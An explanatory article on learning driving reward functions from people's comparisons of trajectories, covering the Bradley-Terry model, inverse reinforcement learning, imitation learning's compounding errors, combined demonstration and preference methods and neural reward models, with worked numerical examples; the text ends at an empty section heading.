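# Learning reward functions for autonomous driving from human comparisons of trajectories

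## What does it mean to learn a driving reward from comparisons?

Learning a driving reward from comparisons is a way to teach a self-driving car what counts as good driving. People look at two ways a car could move through the same traffic situation and say which is better. A program then looks for a scoring rule, called the reward, that agrees with as many of their answers as possible. The car can use the reward on the road to choose between options, or engineers can use it beforehand to train the driving software.

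The scoring rule matters most to the planner, the part of the software that works out where the car should go next. The planner takes an estimate of the road and everyone on it and produces a trajectory, which is the car's position and speed at each moment over the next few seconds. Many trajectories are physically possible at any time, and a reward function ranks them by giving each one a number, higher for better driving.

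### A car behind a cyclist

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while traffic approaches in the other lane. The road, the cyclist, the oncoming cars and the car's own starting state make up a scenario. In one trajectory through this scenario, the car slows and waits behind the cyclist until the other lane is clear. In another, it passes immediately and leaves the cyclist a narrow gap.

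British driving rules do not fully settle how a driver should overtake a cyclist. Under Rule 163, in The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, drivers should leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and wait behind if they cannot. But under Rule 169, they should not hold up a long queue of traffic. Under Rule 129, in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, a driver may legally cross a solid double white line to overtake a cyclist only if the road is clear and the cyclist is doing 10 mph or less.

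The test case in *CARE Drive* (2026) is a real incident in which an automated car stayed behind a cyclist for a long time because the road was narrow and had solid double yellow lines down the middle. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts on automated vehicles about a similar scene. In their version, the passenger has a meeting to get to, the cyclist is moving at half the car's speed and the opposite lane is empty. The experts consistently put safety first. They were more flexible about the law, and they traded efficiency and comfort against each other depending on the circumstances.

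### Why writing the reward by hand is hard

The usual starting point is a list of features, which are measured properties of a trajectory such as clearance to the cyclist or progress along the route. In a linear reward function each feature has a weight, the number that sets how much it counts, and the reward is the weighted sum:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) used seven features for simulated driving: the car's distance from the lane centre, its distance from the road edge, its alignment with the road, its distance from other cars, its speed, a preference for the right-hand lane and a penalty for reversing.

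Listing features is easier than setting their weights. A made-up example with only two features, each ranging from 0 to 1, shows how the weights determine the outcome.

| Trajectory | Clearance | Progress | Reward if both weights are 1 | Reward if progress has weight 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Pass with a narrow gap | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The car waits if clearance and progress have equal weights, but squeezes past if the weight on progress is doubled. The definitions of the two features don't determine which weights are better, and a real reward function has more than two features to balance.

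Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked at how researchers had handled this in practice. They reviewed 19 publications that trained driving software by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out behaviour and adjusts itself to collect more reward. For nine of the reward functions they could work out the total reward of two simple trips: one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. The other two got the order right but still tolerated far too many crashes. By the reviewers' estimate, even the most cautious of the nine would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. (One of the nine came from a racing video game,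 where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

The results show that competent people can write down a plausible sum of driving terms and get something badly wrong, though these were research prototypes and commercial cars may not have such rewards. Part of the trouble was that 13 of the 19 publications rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, instead of the outcomes people care about. That habit is unhelpful behind a cyclist, because the car has to leave the centre of its lane to give the cyclist room.

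All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error, adjusting weights or terms by hand until the trained car behaved acceptably. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the labour involved, though in a simpler task than driving. In its experiment, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners set the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, to match an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. Those who worked without a running score of their agreement with the expert changed the weights 50 times on average. Those who had the score still made 44 changes, but ended up with better landings.

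The field has settled on some standard hand-written formulas for scoring driving. These rule-based scores grade every trajectory in the same way, on criteria such as collisions, lane keeping, progress and comfort. They take little compute and are easy to reproduce, and anyone can see why a trajectory lost points. Their weakness is that they can't adjust when the right trade-off between these criteria changes with the situation. For example, a rule that penalises leaving the lane also penalises a driver who sensibly leaves it to get around an obstacle.

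For *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched a large set of recordings for human driving that a standard rule-based score rated poorly, then asked annotators whether the driving was reasonable in context. The annotators marked only 15.3% of the resulting 33,577 two-second windows as failures, so a low score in these windows was usually a false alarm. This percentage doesn't apply to ordinary traffic, because the windows were selected for their low scores.

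### Learning from people instead

If people can recognise good driving but cannot write a formula for it, a model can learn from them instead. One method is imitation learning, which trains a driving model to reproduce demonstrations (recordings of people driving), typically by penalising the distance between the model's trajectory and the one the person drove. It needs no reward function. However, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that this distance can be the same for a smooth trajectory and one full of needless braking.

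Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses the same recordings to infer a reward function under which the demonstrations look near-optimal. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues note in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2017) that one can read each demonstration as an implied preference for what the person did over every other trajectory. If a driver waited behind the cyclist, waiting then counts as better than all the alternatives, including some the driver never considered.

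A comparison is a person's explicit judgment of which of two trajectories through the same scenario is better. The main argument for using comparisons is that people find them manageable. Knox and colleagues observe that people have difficulty scoring trajectories consistently but sometimes find it easy to judge one better than another. *Gen-Drive* (2024) makes the same case for whole traffic scenes, which even human evaluators struggle to label with reward values. Most people would struggle to say whether a narrow pass deserves a 3 or a 4, but many could immediately say that they would rather the car had waited.

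### The procedure, step by step

The first step is to choose a scenario, which may come from a recording or a simulator. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* used 40 scenarios, each consisting of a starting state for the user's car and a fixed trajectory for one other car.

The next step is to generate candidate trajectories. That study took 19 plausible reward functions, excluding any that encouraged crashing, and computed trajectories that were each optimal under one of them. Choosing between two trajectories was therefore in effect choosing between two reward functions. *Gen-Drive* measures how much the planned trajectories differ and filters out those that collide or leave the road, since no human opinion is needed to recognize these failures.

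A person, called the rater, then sees two of the candidates and says which is better. The pair and its scenario form a query. Answering takes raters time, so much of the research is about which queries to ask.

The program then fits the weights so that the preferred trajectory gets the higher reward. In the table above, if a rater prefers waiting, the clearance weight must be at least about 0.71 times the progress weight, and if the rater prefers the narrow pass, it must be at most that. Real answers contradict one another, so most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one trajectory.

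The learned reward can only reflect what its features measure. If no feature measures clearance to cyclists, no number of answers will make the reward sensitive to it. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) addressed this by having a neural network learn an additional feature from the comparisons. The resulting reward predicted people's choices better than one with hand-coded features alone. Other projects drop the list of features and train a neural network, called a reward model, to output the reward of a trajectory.

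Engineers can then use the fitted reward in two ways. While the car is driving, the planner can generate several trajectories, score them with the reward and follow the best one. This helps only if at least one of them is good. If every candidate passes too close to the cyclist, the planner can only pick the least bad. The reward can also serve as the training signal for reinforcement learning, which changes the driving model itself. Some recent methods skip the separate reward and train the driving model directly on the comparisons.

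The last step is to test the learned reward. One test is whether it agrees with human comparisons that were not used to fit it. Another is to examine the driving it produces, in an open-loop or a closed-loop test. An open-loop test grades a planned trajectory against a recording, and the plan has no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulation that responds to it, so an oncoming car can brake when the self-driving car pulls out, and a small steering error can grow into a large one. Open-loop scores are easy to run and reproduce, but Yang and colleagues regard them as auxiliary evidence because they leave out these effects.

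A team can do these steps once, with a fixed set of answers, or repeat them, using the reward fitted in each round to produce new trajectories for the raters.

### Where the idea came from

The approach grew out of preference learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from statements that one thing is better than another instead of from numerical targets. One of its standard problems is label ranking, where the program learns to order a set of options for each new case. Wirth and colleagues give the example of ranking the actions available in a given state. Their survey also covers algorithms from 2011 and 2012 that used preferences between whole trajectories.

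Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, built on label ranking and applied the idea to simulated driving. They described their questions as new because people had to choose between continuous trajectories of a vehicle that obeys the laws of motion and drives among other moving agents.

They gave two reasons why learning a reward is difficult. The first is that people often cannot supply the usual kinds of training data. Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate, such as the motion of a robot arm with many joints or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and it is also hard to assign a numerical reward to an action or a trajectory. They use comparisons to address this, because a person can judge a manoeuvre without being able to perform it.

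The second problem is that the learned reward depends strongly on the environments and trajectories seen in training. To address this, the researchers had the algorithm construct its own queries so that each answer would narrow down the possible rewards as much as possible. In simulated driving, this method reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose or construct their queries. The researchers then tried it with real people.

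Well-chosen queries reduce the number of answers needed, but the reward still depends on what the raters saw. Under Rule 163 of the Highway Code, for example, drivers should give cyclists more space at night and in bad weather. If every query shows a dry road in daylight, the answers contain no information about how much more space to give in those conditions, and a linear reward with no feature for darkness or rain will assign a metre of clearance the same value as on a dry road in daylight.

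## Why ask people to compare trajectories when recordings of human driving are plentiful?

Recordings of human driving are much easier to get than comparisons. A car with sensors records demonstrations for as long as someone drives it, and nobody has to answer questions. *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2018) describes a project at the Chinese company Baidu that used more than 1,000 hours of expert driving. The case for comparisons therefore depends on whether they provide information that recordings lack.

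### What a recording shows

A demonstration shows only the trajectory the driver took, not which others the driver considered or how close the decision was. Inverse reinforcement learning has to supply those alternatives before it can infer a reward.

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this for drivers on a stretch of US Highway 101. They cut each driver's recording into five-second pieces. For each piece, a program generated other trajectories from the same starting state, with up to 11 target speeds and up to three lanes to end in. A simple simulation then estimated how the surrounding cars would have reacted. The researchers assumed that a driver picks among such trajectories with a probability that rises with the reward:

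P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / [exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂)) + … + exp(R(τ_M))]

Here τ is the trajectory the driver took, τ₁ to τ_M are the generated ones, and R is the weighted sum of features. This is the maximum-entropy form of inverse reinforcement learning. It is called that because, of all the probability distributions that match the average features of the human driving, this one has the highest entropy, which means it requires the fewest other assumptions. It also allows for drivers who usually take a good trajectory but not always the best.

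The program searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. It compares the features of the human trajectories with the average features its current weights predict. If the humans kept more clearance than predicted, for example, the program increases the weight on clearance.

The result depends on the generated alternatives, as the made-up cyclist example shows. Suppose a recorded driver waited behind the cyclist. The table gives the probability of that choice under two sets of weights, first when the narrow pass is the only alternative, then when a full stop (clearance 1.0, progress 0) is also available.

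| Trajectories in the sum | Probability of waiting if both weights are 1 | Probability of waiting if progress has weight 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait, narrow pass | 55% | 43% |
| Wait, narrow pass, full stop | 40% | 36% |

The recording is evidence for equal weights in both rows, but weaker evidence in the second. A driver who could have stopped and didn't must care somewhat about progress. We don't know whether the driver ever thought of stopping, because the program added that option.

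When the sum includes only two trajectories, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. Mathematically, a demonstration is therefore a choice from a larger set. In practice, unlike the driver in a demonstration, a rater has seen the rejected trajectory.

Huang and colleagues got more accurate predictions when they fitted a separate reward for each driver than when all drivers shared one. They measured accuracy by closeness to what the driver did, which doesn't show whether the driver, or a passenger, would have called the predicted driving good.

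### How small errors compound

The main difficulty with imitation learning appears once the model drives by itself.

A model trained on recordings of expert driving learns only from situations that an expert got into. On the road, the model's own output determines its next input. If it steers slightly too far left, its next input differs a little from anything in the recordings, and its next output is likely to be a little worse. Yang and colleagues describe how a small deviation from the lane centre can grow in this way until the car leaves the road. The recordings contain few examples of a driver recovering from such a deviation, so they offer little help.

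Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bound the number of mistakes an imitating model can make. If the model errs with probability ε at each step in situations that the expert visits, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε. The T is squared because the first mistake can come at any of the T steps and can cause mistakes at every later step. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, isolated mistakes would average 0.1 per drive, but the worst case is an average of 10.

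The worst case can be far worse when actions are continuous, as steering and braking are. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that in some control problems a simple imitator's error grows exponentially with the number of steps, even if disturbances to the system would die out on their own. In their construction, the demonstrations fit two different systems equally well, and a correction that stabilises one destabilises the other. The result also covers inverse reinforcement learning when the learner can't interact with the environment, so learning a reward from recordings is not enough by itself to avoid the problem.

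The proof assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions. Engineers can model a car's own motion well, though the reactions of other drivers are harder to predict. Simchowitz and colleagues also found remedies that need no extra interaction. Demonstrations that are sufficiently spread out can prevent the blow-up. In their simulations, committing to several actions at a time also helped, as did using a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise.

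*From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) reports this problem even in a driving model built on a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in a widely used driving simulator, treats low error on held-out recordings as necessary but not sufficient to show that a model can drive.

One established way to prepare a driving model for cases missing from human recordings is to let it drive, have an expert supply the right action in the situations it gets into, and retrain it on those actions. The expert has to produce a good trajectory from an awkward position, which is harder than comparing two. For example, a query can show two recoveries by a car that starts halfway out of its lane, and the rater only has to say which is better.

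### Do people want a car to drive as they do?

Even a perfect copy of someone's driving may not be what that person wants from a self-driving car. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. In the first session, each participant drove a 9.6-mile track with a steering wheel and pedals. In a later session the same people sat as passengers while the simulated car drove parts of the track in four styles:

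- the participant's own, replayed from the first session
- an aggressive style
- a defensive style, with more distance to other cars
- the style of another participant

Participants did not know that one of the driving styles was their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recorded steering to make that style harder to recognise. After each of four driving tasks, participants rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

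Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and the preferred styles were significantly more defensive than the participants' own driving. Depending on the task, between 80% and 93% of participants preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was. One participant said of a replay of their own driving that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

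The evidence for a general wish for more caution is weaker than the main finding suggests. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks. On a third, where many participants had driven very defensively, the average preferred style was more aggressive than their own. The sample was small and young, the simulator didn't move, and people could choose among only four styles. Still, the results undermine the assumption that a driver's recordings reveal how that driver wants to be driven. People need to see the driving and judge it, because many would describe a style that isn't theirs if asked to describe the one they prefer.

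### What demonstrations do better

A recorded trajectory comes with real timing and the real reactions of other road users. It also contains far more information than a comparison.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* that a comparison can yield at most one bit of information, because it has only two possible answers. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Ten comparisons can therefore distinguish at most 1,024 (2¹⁰) candidate reward functions. In practice they distinguish fewer. If the program already assigns 90% probability to one answer, the comparison yields at most 0.47 bits on average, and careless answers reduce that further.

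A driver who picks one of 33 trajectories, the most that Huang and colleagues generated for a scene, can convey up to five bits of information. A real driver chooses from a continuous range of speeds and paths, so the limit is higher. But this information is imprecise, because a recording of late braking looks the same whether the driver prefers to brake late or was briefly inattentive.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

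These strengths suggest using both sources. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) does so with a method called DemPref. It keeps a probability for every possible set of weights, and all sets start out equally probable. A demonstration raises the probability of the sets that would give it a high reward, which narrows the search to a rough region. The program then chooses pairs of trajectories for the person to compare, and each answer shifts the probabilities again.

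The researchers first tested DemPref on simulated users whose true weights they knew. They measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones after 10 comparisons, then counted how many comparisons it took to get equally close without a demonstration.

| Simulated task | Comparisons after one demonstration | Comparisons with no demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving on a highway | 10 | 30 |
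| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration thus replaced 20 comparisons in the driving task. But these demonstrations were unusually good, because a program computed them from the true weights. Using three demonstrations instead of one sped up learning on the driving task only in the early stages, and slowed it on the robot arm. Palan and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the poorer quality of the arm demonstrations, which pulled the starting estimate away from the true weights.

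A variant of the method keeps the person's demonstration on screen as a third option beside the two new trajectories. If the person prefers a new one, it replaces the demonstration in the next query. In simulated driving with a poor initial demonstration, 10 such queries achieved what would otherwise have taken well over 25.

In the test with real people, 15 participants trained a physical robot arm both by inverse reinforcement learning from five demonstrations and by DemPref from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the arm did the task better when trained with DemPref, and they preferred DemPref for future use (p = 0.02 for both). They did not find DemPref significantly easier, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each query.

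The arm trained on demonstrations alone often made no attempt to reach its goal. It had learned to avoid the obstacle too strongly, and the obstacle stood closer to the arm in the test than in training. A car could fail in the same way, since it will meet gaps and distances that its demonstrations did not include. But the advantage may be smaller for driving, because participants had to steer the arm from a keyboard and many found it hard, whereas most adults can drive a car.

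In the journal version of this work, Bıyık and colleagues proved that collecting demonstrations before comparisons yields at least as much information as collecting them afterward. A demonstration adds the same information whenever it arrives, but having it first lets the program choose more informative comparisons. In simulations with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better.

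They also derived a rule for when to stop. Each query imposes some burden, such as taking up the rater's time, and the program should stop asking once the burden of even the best remaining query would outweigh the value of its information. Someone still has to decide how many seconds of a rater's time one bit of information is worth. The proof also doesn't establish how many demonstrations to collect before the switch, which matters because too many poor ones can do harm.

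### Making comparisons out of recordings

Baidu's method generates comparisons from recorded driving, without raters. For each recorded moment, Fan and colleagues sampled random trajectories from the same starting state and treated the human trajectory as better than each of them. They then trained a small neural network to give the human trajectory in each pair a higher score than the random one. The recordings supplied 718 million usable frames, which yielded 2.8 billion pairs, far more than raters could have compared.

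Both trajectories in a pair start from the same situation. This matters because average speed and clearance differ greatly between a highway and a crowded street, and a program that pools all the data can treat those differences as differences in driving quality. To test the effect of pairing, the researchers trained a second network to label single, unpaired trajectories as human or random. They then used each network to choose the car's speed in more than 3,400 simulated cases. Neither version crashed. The paired version kept its forward acceleration and braking within the set limit 99.3% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the other. It kept changes in acceleration, which passengers feel as jolts, within their limit 97.8% of the time, compared with 71.2%. By late July 2018, cars using the tuned reward had covered more than 25,000 miles on real roads. Fan and colleagues report good performance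 on those roads, but no comparison with a reward that engineers had tuned by hand.

The method depends on Fan and colleagues' explicit assumption that, on average, the human trajectory ranks near the top of all those possible from the same starting state. This is very plausible when the alternatives are random trajectories, since most of them will be poor, but less certain when the alternatives are ones a competent planner might propose.

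Data from the self-driving company Waymo allow a rough check. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) assembled 4,021 recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. For part of the set, trained raters scored three trajectories per scenario from 0 to 10. They took off two points for an unsafe, illegal or late response and one for needless braking or poor progress. Any other trajectory that stays close enough to a rated one receives the same rating. If it strays, its score falls, to a minimum of 4.

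*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trajectories the cars actually drove average 8.13 on this measure. That is consistent with recorded driving being near the top on average, but not with every recording being flawless. The number is hard to interpret more exactly. Even the best of the three rated trajectories sometimes scored as low as 6, and a recorded trajectory can lose points just for falling between two rated ones. Waymo's recordings also mix human driving with driving by its own software, so the average doesn't measure human driving alone.

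A model that only imitates recorded driving has roughly the same ceiling. Rowe and colleagues trained a model by imitation, and it scored 8.12 on the same scenarios, almost exactly the level of the recordings. They then trained it further with the raters' scores as the reward. Its score on a separate test set rose from 7.91 to 7.99, a small gain from judgments on only 479 scenarios.

Xu and colleagues found more direct evidence that copying human driving more closely doesn't always mean driving better. Across 19 models submitted to Waymo's public leaderboard, closeness to the recorded trajectory was only loosely related to the rater-based score. One of the models closest to the recordings scored below most of the others, and one that was further from the recordings than many ranked near the top.

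Training on billions of automatic pairs, each ranking the recorded human trajectory above a random one, teaches a program to tell human driving from poor driving. It may teach the program little about choosing between two competent options, such as waiting behind a cyclist or passing once the road is clear. If the recorded driver made a mistake, every pair from that moment also trains the program to prefer the mistake, because no rater reviews the pairs.

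### What nobody will demonstrate

The limits of demonstrations are clearest in dangerous situations, because no driver will stage a near-collision to show a car how to avoid one. Bıyık and colleagues describe a person who teaches a car to merge by demonstrating it in front of a few ordinary vehicles. The car later meets an aggressive driver, copies the demonstrated merge, and has an accident. They note that people are unwilling, and often unable, to demonstrate every possible situation.

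Ordinary recordings capture some emergencies, but each one shows only what one driver did, possibly in a panic. Fan and colleagues point out that such scenes are also extremely hard to reproduce, because other road users would respond to anything the car did differently. In their final model, Huang and colleagues set the weight for collisions by hand at −10 instead of learning it from their highway recordings, because the fixed weight gave more accurate predictions.

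People can compare responses to a dangerous situation without putting anyone in danger. For example, a rater can watch two simulations of a cyclist falling in front of a car, one where the car brakes in its lane and one where it swerves onto the verge, and say which response was better. But someone first has to find or build the scenario and predict what the cyclist and the other cars would do in each case.

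## How are people's answers turned into a reward function?

A rater answers each query with a single choice, A or B. To turn many such choices into a reward function, a program needs a formula for the reward and a formula for how a person with that reward would answer. It then looks for the weights in the reward formula that make the raters' actual answers likely. The simplest version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum and that raters always pick one side. Later work has relaxed these assumptions, though some of the resulting methods need far more answers.

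### From a pair of trajectories to a probability

Researchers write the features of a trajectory as a list φ and the weights as a list w, which shortens the linear reward to R = w·φ. For a quantity that varies along the trajectory, such as speed, the feature is usually a total or an average over time. The difference in reward between trajectories A and B is then

R_A − R_B = w·(φ_A − φ_B)

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, start from an ideal rater, who prefers A exactly when this difference is positive. To allow for hesitation and mistakes, they then use the Bradley-Terry model:

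P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

If the rewards are equal, the probability that a person chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 98% if it is higher by 4. The model therefore predicts that people will contradict themselves often when two trajectories are about equally good, and rarely when one is much better.

Because only differences count, comparisons can't show how much weight a linear reward should give to a feature that is the same in both trajectories. Rain, for example, is the same in both, so it cancels out. To represent people's preference for giving cyclists more room in the rain, the reward needs a feature that combines room and rain, such as clearance multiplied by rainfall.

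### From answers to weights

For any candidate weights, the formula gives a probability for each answer a rater gave. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole set of answers. A program can search for the weights with the highest likelihood, usually by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the likelihood. For one answer it is

loss = −[μ ln P(A) + (1 − μ) ln P(B)]

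where μ is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B. Surprising answers change the weights most. If the current weights gave the chosen trajectory a probability of only 10%, the answer pulls on them nine times as hard as if they had given it 90%.

The alternative, as in DemPref, is to revise a degree of belief in every possible set of weights after each answer, using Bayes' rule:

new belief in w ∝ P(answer, given w) × old belief in w

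The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The program rescales the results so that the beliefs add up to 1.

A small example shows the calculation. The features are clearance and progress, and the program considers only three sets of weights, which start out equally likely. Trajectory A has 0.4 more clearance than B and 0.4 less progress. The rater chooses A. The last two columns repeat the calculation with differences of 2.0 instead of 0.4. (The features in this example can range more widely than the 0 to 1 of the earlier cyclist table.)

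| Weights (clearance, progress) | Chance of choosing A | Belief after "A" | Chance of choosing A, differences of 2.0 | Belief after "A", differences of 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | 0.599 | 0.40 | 0.881 | 0.59 |
| (1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.33 | 0.500 | 0.33 |
| (1, 2) | 0.401 | 0.27 | 0.119 | 0.08 |

In the first row, A's lead is 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, which gives a chance of 0.599. Multiplying by the starting belief of 1/3 and dividing by the total for all three rows gives 0.40.

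The answer changes the beliefs only a little when the trajectories are similar, because even a rater who cares more about progress would often choose A. It takes four such answers in a row to raise the belief in (2, 1) to 0.59, the level reached after one answer with the larger differences.

Contradictory answers are also informative. If the rater sees the pair with differences of 2.0 twice and chooses A the first time and B the second, the beliefs become 0.23, 0.54 and 0.23. Someone who wavers between two very different trajectories probably values clearance and progress about equally.

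Real weights can take any value, so a program can't list them all. Bıyık and Sadigh instead draw 1,000 sets of weights at random, favoring sets with a higher belief, and use this sample to choose the next queries.

### Why the weights need a maximum length

Doubling every weight doubles every reward and leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged. The choice of trajectory therefore depends only on the direction of w, meaning the weights' relative sizes.

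The length of w (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) still affects the predicted answers. In the example, multiplying all the weights by five raises the probability of choosing A from 0.599 to 0.881, just as multiplying the feature differences by five would. Scaling up w therefore describes a rater with the same tastes who answers more consistently.

Bıyık and Sadigh limit the length of the weight vector w to 1. If a rater's answers are all consistent with one ranking, lengthening w always makes those answers more probable, so without a limit the search for the most likely weights may never end.

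The limit makes the units of the features important. If the feature differences between two trajectories also have a length of 1, no permitted weights can predict an answer with more than 73% confidence, however obvious the choice is to people. (The weights in the example are longer than 1, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

### Allowing "about equal"

People forced to choose between two equally good trajectories answer arbitrarily. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) let people express no preference and set μ to ½ in the loss for those answers. The loss is then smallest when the two trajectories have equal rewards.

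In the example with differences of 2.0, an "about equal" answer changes the beliefs to 0.28, 0.44 and 0.28. With differences of 0.4, it barely changes them, because all three sets of weights already predict that A and B are almost equally likely to be chosen. Two "about equal" answers have the same effect as one answer of A and one of B for the same pair.

This is a workaround, since the Bradley-Terry model gives a tie no probability. The workaround also treats a rater who finds two trajectories equally good the same as one who can't tell which is better. But *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which an option to express uncertainty made answering easier.

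### Learning a feature from the answers

Katz and colleagues used comparisons to learn a feature missing from their hand-coded set. They started with four features for simulated driving: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding the other car. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 queries. The researchers then trained a small neural network on 70 of each driver's answers to produce a fifth feature, and used the other 30 to pick the best of 40 training runs.

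On 75 further queries, the fifth feature improved the predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted best.

Adding the learned feature also made the highest-reward trajectories vary between drivers, whereas with the hand-coded features alone they were almost identical for nearly all the drivers. The new trajectories stayed on the road and avoided collisions, except for the one driver whose predictions had not improved. A more flexible reward can thus go wrong in ways that a simple one doesn't, so engineers have to check the driving it produces as well as the accuracy of its predictions.

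A learned feature also depends on the network's inputs. For one driver, the feature was highest just to the left of the other car, which the researchers interpreted as a wish to keep up with traffic. But it had the same value ahead of the other car as behind it, because the network received only the distance between the two cars. After the researchers added an input that showed whether the gap was growing, the feature was higher ahead of the other car than behind it.

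### Rewards that aren't a straight line

A linear reward always favours an extreme. With a positive weight on speed, faster is always better, and with a negative weight, slower is. Katz and colleagues avoided this with a hand-made feature, −(v − 1)², which is highest when the speed v equals a target of 1, but the designer has to know the target beforehand.

A Gaussian process avoids this by learning the shape of the reward. It is a probability distribution over functions, with the assumption that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. When a rater prefers A, the estimated reward rises for A and, to a lesser degree, for similar trajectories. The method also tracks how uncertain the reward is at each point.

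Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues compared a Gaussian process reward with a linear one in simulated driving. They used up to 200 queries and simulated raters whose true rewards they knew. When the true reward was curved, the Gaussian process predicted the raters' answers better than the linear reward, whose accuracy varied widely from run to run. When the true reward was linear, the linear method learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up.

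In a test with ten people, a robot played mini-golf. After 15 comparisons, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of answers and the linear reward predicted 62%. Participants rated the Gaussian process's shots 6.9 out of 9 and the linear reward's 3.4. These results probably overstate the Gaussian process's advantage for driving, because some of the targets lay in the middle of the robot's range, where a linear reward can never have its maximum. Each person's accuracy was also measured on only five test questions.

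Gaussian processes also learn more slowly as the number of features grows. The journal version, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), added a simulated swimming robot with ten features. When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process was still behind the linear method after 200 queries.

### Rewards that change with the traffic

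People may also want different things at different moments. A driver might let one car cut in, become frustrated, and close the gap when the next car tries. The two choices seem contradictory if a program uses a single set of weights to represent the driver's preferences.

*Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019) models the rater with two sets of reward weights, one for each mood. Further weights set the probability of each mood, given what has just happened on the drive. To capture a change of mood, the paper uses longer queries, in which the rater watches an opening clip and compares two ways to continue it. The next comparison starts where the chosen trajectory ended.

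The method recovered both sets of weights for simulated raters who switched. With ten real people, it found almost no switching. Each person's two sets of weights were so similar that the average rewards they produced differed by only 6% to 12%. Participants rated trajectories based on their learned weights higher than ones based on altered weights, so the method had learned something about their preferences.

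The study doesn't settle whether drivers' preferences change with the traffic. The researchers suggest that their simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry. They also note that legal driving covers only a small part of all possible rewards, so most queries were used to find it. A linear reward would have described these ten people almost as well.

### Replacing the whole sum with a neural network

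When a reward model replaces the weighted sum, the rest of the method stays the same, including the Bradley-Terry model and the cross-entropy loss.

According to the 2023 paper by Bıyık and colleagues, neural rewards typically need tens of thousands of comparisons. Katz and colleagues used only 70 per person, but their network had only about 600 adjustable numbers and relied heavily on hand-coded features. They warn that a reward made only of learned features might need too much data. Baidu avoided this problem by generating its pairs from recordings.

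A reward model can also contain an error that comparisons between equally long trajectories don't reveal. If the model adds the same bonus for every second of driving, the bonus cancels out in these comparisons and the predicted answers don't change. But Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that such a bonus can reverse the best behaviour when trips vary in length. In their example, a program that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal does best by getting there quickly, but if it gains a point per step instead, it does best by never arriving. This matters little for a planner that ranks trajectories of equal length, but a great deal if engineers use the reward for reinforcement learning over whole trips.

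### Learning preferences without trading away the rules

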